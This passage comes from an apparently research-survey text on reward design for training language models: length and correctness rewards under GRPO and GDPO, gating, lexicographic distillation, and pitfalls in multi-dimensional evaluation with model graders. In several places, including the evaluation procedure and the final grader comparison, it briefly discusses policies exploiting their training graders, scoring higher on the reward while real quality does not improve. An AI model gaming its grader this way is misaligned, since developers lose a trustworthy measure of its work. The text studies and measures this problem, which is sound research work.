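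Counting correct claims doesn't show whether they answer the question. The list of facts about immigration law would score well in this table, so the comparison with the base model's answers matters. In that comparison, the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added made more difference than either term that counted facts.

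## Rewarding correctness and brevity together

The accuracy rewards in the previous section often shortened answers as a side effect. Developers also reward brevity directly, usually by adding a length term to a correctness reward. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, so grader error matters much less than it did in medicine. The correctness and length terms can still conflict, largely because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

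### Reasoning traces and final answers

A reasoning model's written working, or reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens even when the final answer is one line. A shorter trace saves time and computing costs, while a shorter final answer takes less effort to read.

Most studies of length rewards in mathematics measure the length of either the reasoning trace alone or the trace and final answer together. The trace is usually far longer than the answer, so either measure can fall sharply even if the answer becomes no more concise.

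Whether a shorter trace lowers accuracy depends on the task. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained a small model to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in photographs. They rewarded traces of a set length, ranging from at most 20 characters to 60–80 characters, and accuracy fell as the traces grew. Identifying a car depends mostly on seeing it correctly, so extra text adds little. In mathematics, a correct answer often depends on the intermediate steps, so cutting them can lower accuracy.

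### How GRPO discards part of the reward

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an answer within a length limit earns another, and the policy samples two answers to each question. GRPO adds up each answer's points, subtracts the average of the two totals and divides by their standard deviation. The last column shows the result of normalising each reward separately before adding them.

| First answer | Second answer | Total points | GRPO advantages | Normalised separately |
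|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Correct, long | 0, 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0, 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Wrong, short | Correct, long | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Wrong, short | Wrong, long | 1, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

In a group of two answers with totals of 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, both are 1. The advantages are therefore −1 and +1 in either case, so an answer that satisfies both criteria gets no more reinforcement than one that satisfies only one. In a larger group, GRPO still ranks the answers correctly (totals of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22), but the advantages don't show how much better the best answers to one question are than the best answers to another.

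The case in the last row is more harmful. When every answer is wrong, only the length reward varies, so the model learns only to be brief. Giving length a small weight doesn't help. Suppose a model loses 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, and two wrong answers have 3,000 and 3,100 tokens. Their rewards are −0.030 and −0.031, but GRPO still gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it would give a right and a wrong answer.

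This happens most often on hard questions. With 16 answers per question, a model that is right 10% of the time gets every answer wrong in about 19% of groups. At 2%, it gets every answer wrong in about 72% of groups. So the questions that may need the longest reasoning are the ones on which the model most often learns only to write less.

### Normalising each reward separately

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the separate normalisation in the table's last column. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, calculates the advantage of answer *j* as follows:

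$$A_j=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

Here *r<sub>k,j</sub>* is the answer's score on reward *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is that reward's weight, *n* is the number of rewards and *G* is the number of answers in the group. GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

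GDPO can still fail to distinguish between answers. In the table's third row, one answer is ahead on correctness and the other on length, and the two advantages cancel. With equal weights, GDPO also can't distinguish between three answers when two meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second, although Liu and colleagues suggest it would. Each answer's two normalised scores are opposites, so they add up to zero.

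A simpler fix is to keep GRPO's sum but not divide by the standard deviation, so that totals of 0 and 2 produce larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that involved calling software tools, the model used the required format correctly in 0% of tests, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

For mathematics, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. The table gives accuracy, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. MATH is a broad set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder contest for strong school students.

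| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, MATH | 84.3% (35.0%) | 83.6% (1.5%) | 86.2% (0.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MATH | 94.6% (11.3%) | 93.9% (0.8%) | 93.9% (0.1%) |
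| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across the five tests, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. The accuracy advantage was clearest on AIME, but there both methods left every model less accurate than before training. GDPO therefore reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers on hard problems, but did not eliminate it.

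In coding tasks, Liu and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests and, if they passed every test, for staying within a length limit. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for running without errors, the two methods' pass rates were almost the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the limit less often. On one benchmark, adding this reward cut the share of GDPO's programs with bugs from 36.2% to 28.0%, but also lowered their pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%.

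### When separate normalisation makes brevity too strong

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation can change the weights a developer intended. For example, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mathematics model with GDPO on equally weighted rewards for correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. The average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%.

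Their conciseness score for a response of *L* tokens was

$$S=1-0.5\,\frac{L}{16{,}384+L}$$

This score changes slowly with length, while correctness jumps from 0 to 1. Four invented responses show what normalisation does to the difference (the example leaves out reasoning quality):

| Response | Conciseness score | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | 0.836 | −0.95 | +0.45 |
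| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0.789 | −1.05 | −0.69 |
| Correct, 16,000 tokens | 0.753 | +1.03 | +0.45 |
| Correct, 20,000 tokens | 0.725 | +0.97 | −0.22 |

If the correctness and conciseness rewards are added together, being correct adds about nine times as much reward as being the shortest response rather than the longest, so GRPO reinforces both correct responses. GDPO rescales the conciseness scores to vary as much as the correctness scores. It then reinforces the shortest wrong response as strongly as one correct response and discourages the other correct response.

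A larger weight on correctness reduces the problem. With a ratio of 5 to 1, accuracy was still only 60.7%. At 25 to 1, it recovered to 70.0%, and responses averaged 13,300 tokens. Such a high ratio may be necessary because correctness has no effect, whatever its weight, when all answers in a group are right or all are wrong.

Correlated rewards may cause further problems. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried his own version of separate normalisation on a model that searches for information, using five rewards that included answer quality, use of evidence and search cost. None of his four attempts beat a single combined reward that depended on correctness. Verma's explanation is that these qualities rise and fall together, so the separate signals partly cancel. This remains uncertain because one attempt crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and he gives no scores for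 any of them.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts advantages for correlations between rewards and can be combined with GDPO. When combined, however, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not which answers it reinforces.

### Gating brevity on correctness

A gate pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. With a limit of *ℓ* tokens, the length reward becomes

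$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } L\le \ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all earn zero, and the model no longer learns brevity from that group. A short wrong answer also can't score as high as a long correct one, which was possible in the third row of the earlier table.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with and without a gate and varied the weight on length, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. These are the results on AIME, again with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

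| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Without a gate, cutting the length weight to a quarter barely increased how often responses exceeded the length limit, and accuracy stayed below the untrained model's 55.4%. The limit is easy to meet, and models trained at full weight learned to meet it within about 100 steps. With a gate, more responses exceeded the limit but accuracy rose. GDPO with a gate at full weight was more accurate than the untrained model, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the limit, compared with 85.6% before training.

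On MATH, accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.9% in all 16 runs. A developer who tested only on these easier problems would have seen almost no effect from the choice of weight, gate or normalisation.

Other experiments also support gating the length reward on correctness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers. Restricting it to correct answers produced a more accurate model and, perhaps surprisingly, shorter responses. According to the paper, rewarding short wrong answers makes them score about as well as long correct ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct responses.

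A gate solves the problem of groups with only wrong answers, but it can penalise correct answers in groups where most answers are right. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), rewarding short correct answers more than long ones lowers a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. GRPO then makes that answer less likely, although its reward was positive.

*Think Twice* (2026) describes long correct answers being penalised during training. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned 0. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, three of them short and three long. The average reward is (3 + 1.5) / 8, or 0.56, so the long correct answers score below average and get negative advantages.

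When half of the correct answers count as short, long correct answers receive a negative advantage whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct. As the model improved, more groups passed this threshold, and the update began to discourage valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. *Think Twice* attributes a decline in performance to this effect. Its remedy removes the negative advantage for long correct answers but keeps the positive advantage for short correct answers and the penalty for wrong ones.

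### How much brevity accuracy can tolerate

A fixed length penalty cannot suit easy and hard questions equally well, as *PACE* (2026) shows. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, minus α for each token. If a question needs at least *L*\* tokens, α must be below 1/*L*\* for even the shortest correct answer to earn a positive reward. For a problem that needs 10,000 tokens, α must therefore be below 0.0001. Cutting an easy solution from 400 tokens to 200 would then raise its reward by less than 0.02, so the penalty does little to discourage padding.

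In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds to continued pressure by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a bonus for short correct answers. They varied β, the strength of a separate length term for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

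| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| 0, repeated | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers causes the collapse, even when the penalty is tiny. GRPO's normalisation makes that plausible, as the earlier example with a difference of 0.001 points showed. They also argue that the advantages grow without limit as lengths become more similar, but this can't be right, because the advantage is always 1 in size with two answers and can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, with 16.

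The runs in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. One of the two runs with β = 0 collapsed as well, and the largest β delayed the collapse longest. As printed, the formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward than shorter ones, which is the reverse of what the explanation requires. Either the formula contains a sign error or the explanation doesn't fit these runs. The run with a plain length penalty on every answer, right or wrong, is a clearer comparison. It ended at 68.0% accuracy with only 561 tokens.

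Accuracy followed response length more closely than it followed β. Across all checkpoints of the five runs, it was above 86% whenever responses averaged more than 2,500 tokens and below 68% whenever they averaged fewer than 1,500. On this benchmark, the model could drop about half its tokens with little loss of accuracy, but further cuts removed reasoning it needed.

Accuracy fell earlier on harder tests. In the run with β = 0 that did not collapse, it fell by 4.4 points on the MATH problems and by 22.1 points, from 55.3% to 33.2%, on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems.

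To prevent both kinds of failure, Lee and colleagues designed a reward called ACOER. It pays for brevity only in correct answers, compares their length with a moving average and eases the pressure when accuracy drops. Its effect varied with the difficulty of the problem:

| MATH level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% | 97.7% | −79% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | −74% |
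| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | −64% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | −66% |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% | 74.6% | −53% |

Accuracy held on the first four difficulty levels but fell on the hardest, even though the model kept more of its reasoning there. OlympiadBench accuracy stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. AIME accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, but this is only two more correct answers on a 30-problem test.

The effect of response length on accuracy may not change steadily with question difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often Qwen3 models answered them correctly. Length made little difference on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the typical length of a correct response and lower for shorter or longer responses. Extra reasoning can't help much when a model can already solve a question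 without it or can't solve the question at all. But these are comparisons between sampled responses, so some may be long because the model was already failing to find the answer.

Several methods therefore adjust the length penalty to the question's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a long correct answer by the share of answers in the sampled group that are correct. If 10% are correct, the penalty falls to a tenth of its normal strength. Wrong answers still receive the full penalty, but it applies only as a response approaches the maximum length.

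*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) instead encourages more varied reasoning on questions that are hard for the model. As the length penalty increased, responses grew steadily shorter, but accuracy fell only slightly and stayed close to the untrained model's. A strong penalty therefore need not cause a collapse if something else protects the reasoning on hard questions.

### Strict priorities

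A gate makes correctness a condition for the other rewards, but it still adds those rewards together. A lexicographic order is stricter because it ranks the criteria, and a lower one counts only when the higher ones are satisfied.

Jang and colleagues applied this idea in October 2026 through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate teachers. They defined six rewards. One is for a correct final answer, and another is for conciseness, measured by the formula given earlier. For the other four, a language model judges whether the reasoning is valid, is clear, includes a check of the result and avoids unnecessary work.

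They first train specialist models for different rewards, from a shared starting point, to act as teachers. The student model then writes its own responses, and the method checks each one against the rewards in order. A wrong answer goes to the correctness teacher, however long it is. A correct answer with below-average reasoning goes to the reasoning teacher, and only a response that passes both checks can go to the conciseness teacher. The student adjusts its probabilities for each token towards those of the chosen teacher. A further step removes any part of the correction that opposes a higher-ranked teacher.

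One experiment used two teachers and three rewards, with the four reasoning scores averaged into one. These are the scores on three mathematics contests, with 50 responses to each problem:

| Model | Correctness | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning specialist | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Conciseness specialist | 0.711 | 0.708 | 0.813 |
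| Average of both specialists' parameters | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.804 |
| Same average, reasoning counted double | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gated rewards | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Lexicographic distillation | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

Lexicographic distillation had the best correctness and reasoning quality of the combined models, but its scores, including conciseness, were almost the same as the reasoning specialist's. The second teacher therefore added very little brevity, and most of the benefit came from copying a good reasoning model without losing its quality.

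Lexicographic distillation's lead over gated rewards is also small. Its correctness was 1.1 points higher, but its score ranged from 74.1% to 75.1% across three repeated runs, and Jang and colleagues ran the gated version only once. They also gave GDPO an ungated conciseness reward, so they did not test the combination that had worked best for Liu and colleagues.

The drawback of strictness is clearer with a longer list of priorities. With four teachers and five rewards, correctness rose from 0.711 to 0.748 and the validity of the reasoning from 0.755 to 0.805, but scores for checking results and avoiding unnecessary work fell slightly below the untrained model's. The gated model had lower correctness (0.734) but scored higher on both. Teachers near the end of the list are applied only to responses that pass every earlier check, so they have fewer chances to correct the student.

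When Jang and colleagues assigned the four teachers at random, correctness fell below its starting level, so the order matters. Whether it is worth training several specialists depends on how firmly a developer ranks the criteria. Few users would accept a wrong solution because it was brief, but many might accept slightly less self-checking for a much shorter one.

### Length limits on final answers

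When a final answer has to describe something, a limit on length can be too low as well as too high. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe images, with rewards for correct claims, coverage of a reference description and good writing. Without a length rule, the descriptions became 38% shorter. The model apparently avoided errors by saying less, as some models did under the accuracy rewards in the previous section.

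Their solution is to give the writing reward only if the description's length relative to the reference falls within a set range. The first score below measures correctness and completeness, and the second comes from comparisons with other models' descriptions. Higher is better for both.

| Allowed length, relative to the reference | Average length | Correctness and completeness | Comparison score |
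|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 131 | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| Up to 3 times | 80 | 39.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 121 | 46.1 | −17.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 203 | 52.0 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 313 | 54.0 | −62.7 |

The descriptions still shrank when there was only an upper limit on their length, and a lower limit stopped this. Raising the upper limit from two to three times the reference length increased the score for correctness and completeness by two points but reduced the comparison score by almost 44. A developer who looked only at the first score would have chosen the longer descriptions.

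## How evaluation on several dimensions finds a trade-off, and how it can mislead

In the image experiment, the longest descriptions had the best score for correctness and completeness but did worst in comparisons. Evaluators notice such conflicts only if they record several scores for every version of a model. Even then they can draw the wrong conclusion, because the graders may share a bias or react strongly to the wording of their instructions.

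### What a total can hide

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them on ten pass-or-fail criteria. When Llama was given one vague line of instructions, its reviews scored 0.47. A language model then rewrote the instructions once, using feedback on the failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85.

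The share of reviews that passed on conciseness fell from 100% to 50%. The new instructions called for a detailed structure, which helped on other criteria but made the reviews less concise. If all ten criteria had equal weight, this drop would lower the total score by only 0.05 points, so gains on other criteria could easily mask it. Instructions written by experts had a slightly lower total score (0.82), but every review written with them passed on conciseness. Between 40% and 60% of the reviews also contained invented details, a fault that the revision did not fix and that was not visible in the total score.

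The demonstration used only ten papers and did not train the model's weights, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but it suggests that working through a list of failed criteria can cause the shift without training. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of reviews, the revision still raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, but the expert instructions scored higher, at 0.78.

### An evaluation procedure

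A developer who wants to catch such losses during training can proceed as follows:

1. Before training, choose the measures, graders and grading prompts, and score the base model on every measure.
2. Repeat the same tests at regular checkpoints, with the same prompts and length limit.
3. Have a reference grader mark the answers against the training rubric. If its score stops rising while the training grader's score continues to rise, grader error is the likely reason. The exploitation rate described earlier measures this more precisely.
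4. Score the answers on held-out criteria, which play no part in the reward.
5. Have graders compare each answer with the base model's without seeing a rubric, once in each order.
6. Record the length of the answers, the number of claims and the number of false claims.
7. Plot the scores in pairs, such as coverage against factual precision, with one point for each checkpoint.
8. Choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its scores on another.

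The last step matters because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric rewards and tested ten checkpoints on 81 prompts. The best checkpoint scored 0.795, against 0.756 for the base model, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, and perfect answers rose only from 25 to 26. Because both the answers and the grader changed, it is unclear how much of the first gain was luck.

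Missing grades can also distort a comparison. If grading fails on a model's hardest prompts, the model's average goes up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids this by comparing models only on prompts where every model has a valid grade.

Variation between training runs is harder to deal with, because each extra run is expensive. In the same paper's three pairs of runs, ProRubric beat the weighted sum on HealthBench by 5.2, 1.9 and 1.3 points. A developer with only one pair could have reported any of these as the effect.

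### Three checkpoints

These invented results show how the procedure separates a trade-off from an avoidable loss and a measurement effect:

| Measure | Base | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, training grader | 30% | 38% | 46% | 54% |
| Coverage, reference grader | 28% | 35% | 42% | 42% |
| Held-out criteria met | 50% | 55% | 58% | 52% |
| Factual precision | 90% | 91% | 88% | 84% |
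| Conciseness (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Wins against base model, no rubric | – | 60% | 57% | 30% |
| Length (characters) | 2,000 | 2,300 | 3,400 | 5,800 |

By step 100, the model has improved on almost everything. Conciseness is down by 0.2, which could be noise.

Between steps 100 and 200, the model gains seven points of coverage according to the reference grader, and it meets more of the held-out criteria. But it loses three points of precision and almost a point of conciseness. Neither checkpoint is better on every measure, so this is a trade-off among the models tested so far.

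Between steps 200 and 300, the training grader's coverage score rises from 46% to 54%, but the reference grader's does not rise, so the apparent gain is a measurement effect. Every other quality gets worse. The developer can avoid this loss by using the better model from step 200.

Step 100 has higher reference coverage and higher precision than the base model. Step 200 has higher coverage than step 100 but lower precision, and step 300 has the same coverage as step 200 but even lower precision. These two measures are not enough to reject a checkpoint, because one that looks worse on them might be the safest. The comparison therefore has to cover every measure that matters to the reader.

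Adding measures can also make an avoidable loss look like a trade-off. Suppose one checkpoint is worse than another on all seven measures, and each noisy test has an 80% chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, all seven tests will show it only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of the time. In the other cases, the worse checkpoint scores higher on at least one measure by luck. Developers therefore need to know how much each score varies before they treat a small advantage as real.

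### What held-out criteria can detect

Testing a model on new prompts is not enough to find a trade-off if the responses are graded on the same things the training rubric rewards. As described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues' model scored higher after training on HealthBench, which also mostly rewards content, but its overall rating without the rubric fell.

The physicians' general criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measure different things. The same grader scored the same answers on both sets of criteria, so the rise in coverage and the fall in appropriateness must come from what the criteria measure.

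Held-out criteria lose some of this value when developers use them repeatedly to choose between rewards or checkpoints. The policy never trains on them, but the developers select policies that happen to do well on them. A final test needs criteria that were not used to make those choices.

The level of a held-out score also depends on who grades it. Three graders applied the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*:

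| Grader | Base model | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |

All three graders put the models in the same order, and across eleven models the rankings by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna had a correlation of 0.84. But it is only safe to compare scores from the same grader, because the base model's score ranges from 33.7 to 78.0 depending on the grader. If one developer used Doubao-lite and another used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the worst of the three models in the first developer's report would appear to beat the best in the second's.

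### How the prompt shapes comparisons without a rubric

Without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt still includes the instruction "Pay special attention to factual correctness" and the rule that a short, accurate answer should score above a long list with several errors.

That rule affects the overall mark most directly. On the RubricHub medical prompts, the plain average of the five ratings fell by 0.79 after training, while the overall mark fell by 1.02. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings showed the largest drops in both factual correctness (1.11) and the overall mark (1.39), and Claude Opus 4.6's showed the smallest (0.55 and 0.74). The extra emphasis on errors may therefore have enlarged the decline in the overall mark, but it is unlikely to have caused the decline, because the plain average fell too. On HealthBench, the average and the overall mark both fell by 0.24.

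Even so, the overall mark depends partly on how much weight the evaluators chose to give errors, so a developer with different priorities could reach a different verdict from the same ratings.

As mentioned earlier, Ryu and colleagues repeated their medical comparisons with the base model under a second set of instructions, which came from Rezaei and colleagues. The results for five models show how much the prompt matters:

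| Reward used in training | Length (characters) | Wins, first prompt | Wins, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK, β = 1 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| F1, direct check of each unit | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| F1, precision criteria written for each answer | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| F1, precision criteria written for each prompt | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |

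When the prompt changed, the two models with the shortest answers gained 15 to 17 points. The other three gained 41 to 68 points and went from losing to the base model to beating it, so whether training appeared to help or harm them depended on the prompt.

Ryu and colleagues describe FORK as robust to the prompt, which is fair in that it won under both prompts. But the second test left out the coverage rewards. One of the models that recovered had started at 14.3%, so some models trained with the coverage rewards might have recovered too.

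Shan and Shao note in their survey that a rubric's wording, format and required output can also change the scores. Evaluators can guard against this by writing two or three reasonable prompts before they see any results. A conclusion that holds under all of them deserves more confidence than a large effect that appears under only one.

### When graders disagree

The sharpest disagreement is the one over science in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. These percentages leave out ties, as well as pairs in which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The full counts, from 300 pairs in each field, are less extreme:

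| Field | Grader | Prefers base model | Tie or inconsistent | Prefers trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| Science | GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |
| Medicine | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 |
| Medicine | GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 |

GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model in only half of all science pairs, because it had no clear preference in 134 of them. Leaving out these ties made its preference look nearly universal. Even with ties included, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model far more often, in 87% of all pairs compared with 5% for GPT-5.6-luna.

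As described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers even though almost none of them passed when it checked them for useful, non-repetitive material. The pass rate for fitting the user's situation also fell, by 14 to 18 points, while coverage on the wider ResearchQA set rose from 51.8% to 62.9%.

The answers had become fuller and less focused, and the graders apparently disagreed about whether that was an improvement. Averaging their preferences would give a figure near the middle that matches neither view. The separate scores are more useful because a developer can ask users how much they value completeness over focus.

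Other disagreements come from one grader being more lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research systems. Both graders ranked the systems in the same order, but they disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts (21.5%). In 75% of those cases, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. The disagreement rate was higher, at 27.9%, on criteria that required critical analysis.

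A larger panel does not always help. In a separate test on labelled conversations, Gemini 3 Flash alone chose the right label 60.4% of the time, while a majority vote between it and two weaker models was right 57.1% of the time. A panel is useful when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a grader's impression of one quality influences its scores for others. A repetitive answer may look careless and get a low mark for accuracy even if every claim is true. Mahmoud and colleagues asked each grader for all five ratings of both answers in a single response, so a halo effect from the large fall in conciseness could partly explain the falls in relevance and factual correctness.

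Completeness ratings rose under every grader while other ratings fell. A halo effect cannot explain the whole pattern, because a general dislike of the answers would have lowered completeness ratings too. In a separate count of claims, the number of false ones also rose as training continued.

Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit grades every criterion in a separate request to reduce halo effects. Three graders and ten criteria therefore require 30 requests per answer. The benefit may be small for pass-or-fail criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria one at a time, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. They did not repeat this test with the ratings from 1 to 7, which a general impression of the answer could influence more easily.

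Evaluators can test for halo effects by changing one quality at a time. Repeating true sentences in a good answer should lower its score for conciseness but not for factual correctness, and replacing a correct dose with a wrong one should do the reverse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds a general criterion to every rubric and checks it in a similar way. The training grader failed 54.0% of the base model's original answers on this criterion, 56.3% of paraphrased versions and 80.5% of versions with a mildly inappropriate recommendation.

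The grader thus responded to the recommendation and hardly at all to the paraphrase. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the original answers, it found 52.0% of them unjustified. A grader can therefore respond to the right changes and still misjudge an answer's quality.

Rao and Callison-Burch also built a set of 100 short conversations in which they made the qualities conflict, for example by including answers that sound natural but contain errors. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 14 of the 20 answers that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too long. It gave 61 answers the top satisfaction rating, although only 19 were labelled that way. A grader that gives most answers the top rating can record little improvement and may miss a decline.

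A language model wrote both the conversations and their labels, and a second round of labelling agreed only moderately with the first on length. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels. The answers were also short, averaging 167 words. Graders would probably notice padding more easily in the medical answers, which ran to thousands of characters.

### Checking facts from memory

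For the ratings without a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the graders a question and two answers but no documents to check them against. A grader must then judge each claim from its own knowledge. It may accept a common misconception that it shares with the policy, or reject a true but obscure detail. Long answers tend to contain more obscure details, so grading errors may differ between the base model and the trained model.

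In the set of 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash passed 11 of the 28 answers labelled as inaccurate and failed only 2 of the 72 labelled as accurate. If graders miss errors this often in longer answers, they could be undercounting false claims. The change during training could also be larger or smaller than measured, depending on whether the trained model's errors are easier to spot.

The claim-checking systems described earlier search for evidence, but they often reject true claims they cannot find support for. A practical compromise is to sample claims from the base model and the trained model, check them by hand against reliable sources, and see whether the graders miss errors equally often for both models.

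### Agreement with human experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for criteria that pass and the F1 score for criteria that fail. Suppose experts pass 40 of 100 criteria and fail 60. A grader that passes 32 of the 40 and wrongly passes 11 of the 60 disagrees with the experts on 19 verdicts. Its F1 is 0.77 for passes and 0.84 for fails, so its macro-F1 is 0.80.

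| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The three reference graders agree with the experts about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, the better training grader, does just as well, so this test gives no reason to think the reference panel is more accurate. GPT-4o-mini is only three to seven points behind, although policies exploited it far more. Testing a grader on ordinary answers is evidently a poor way to predict how accurate it will be once a policy has trained against it.

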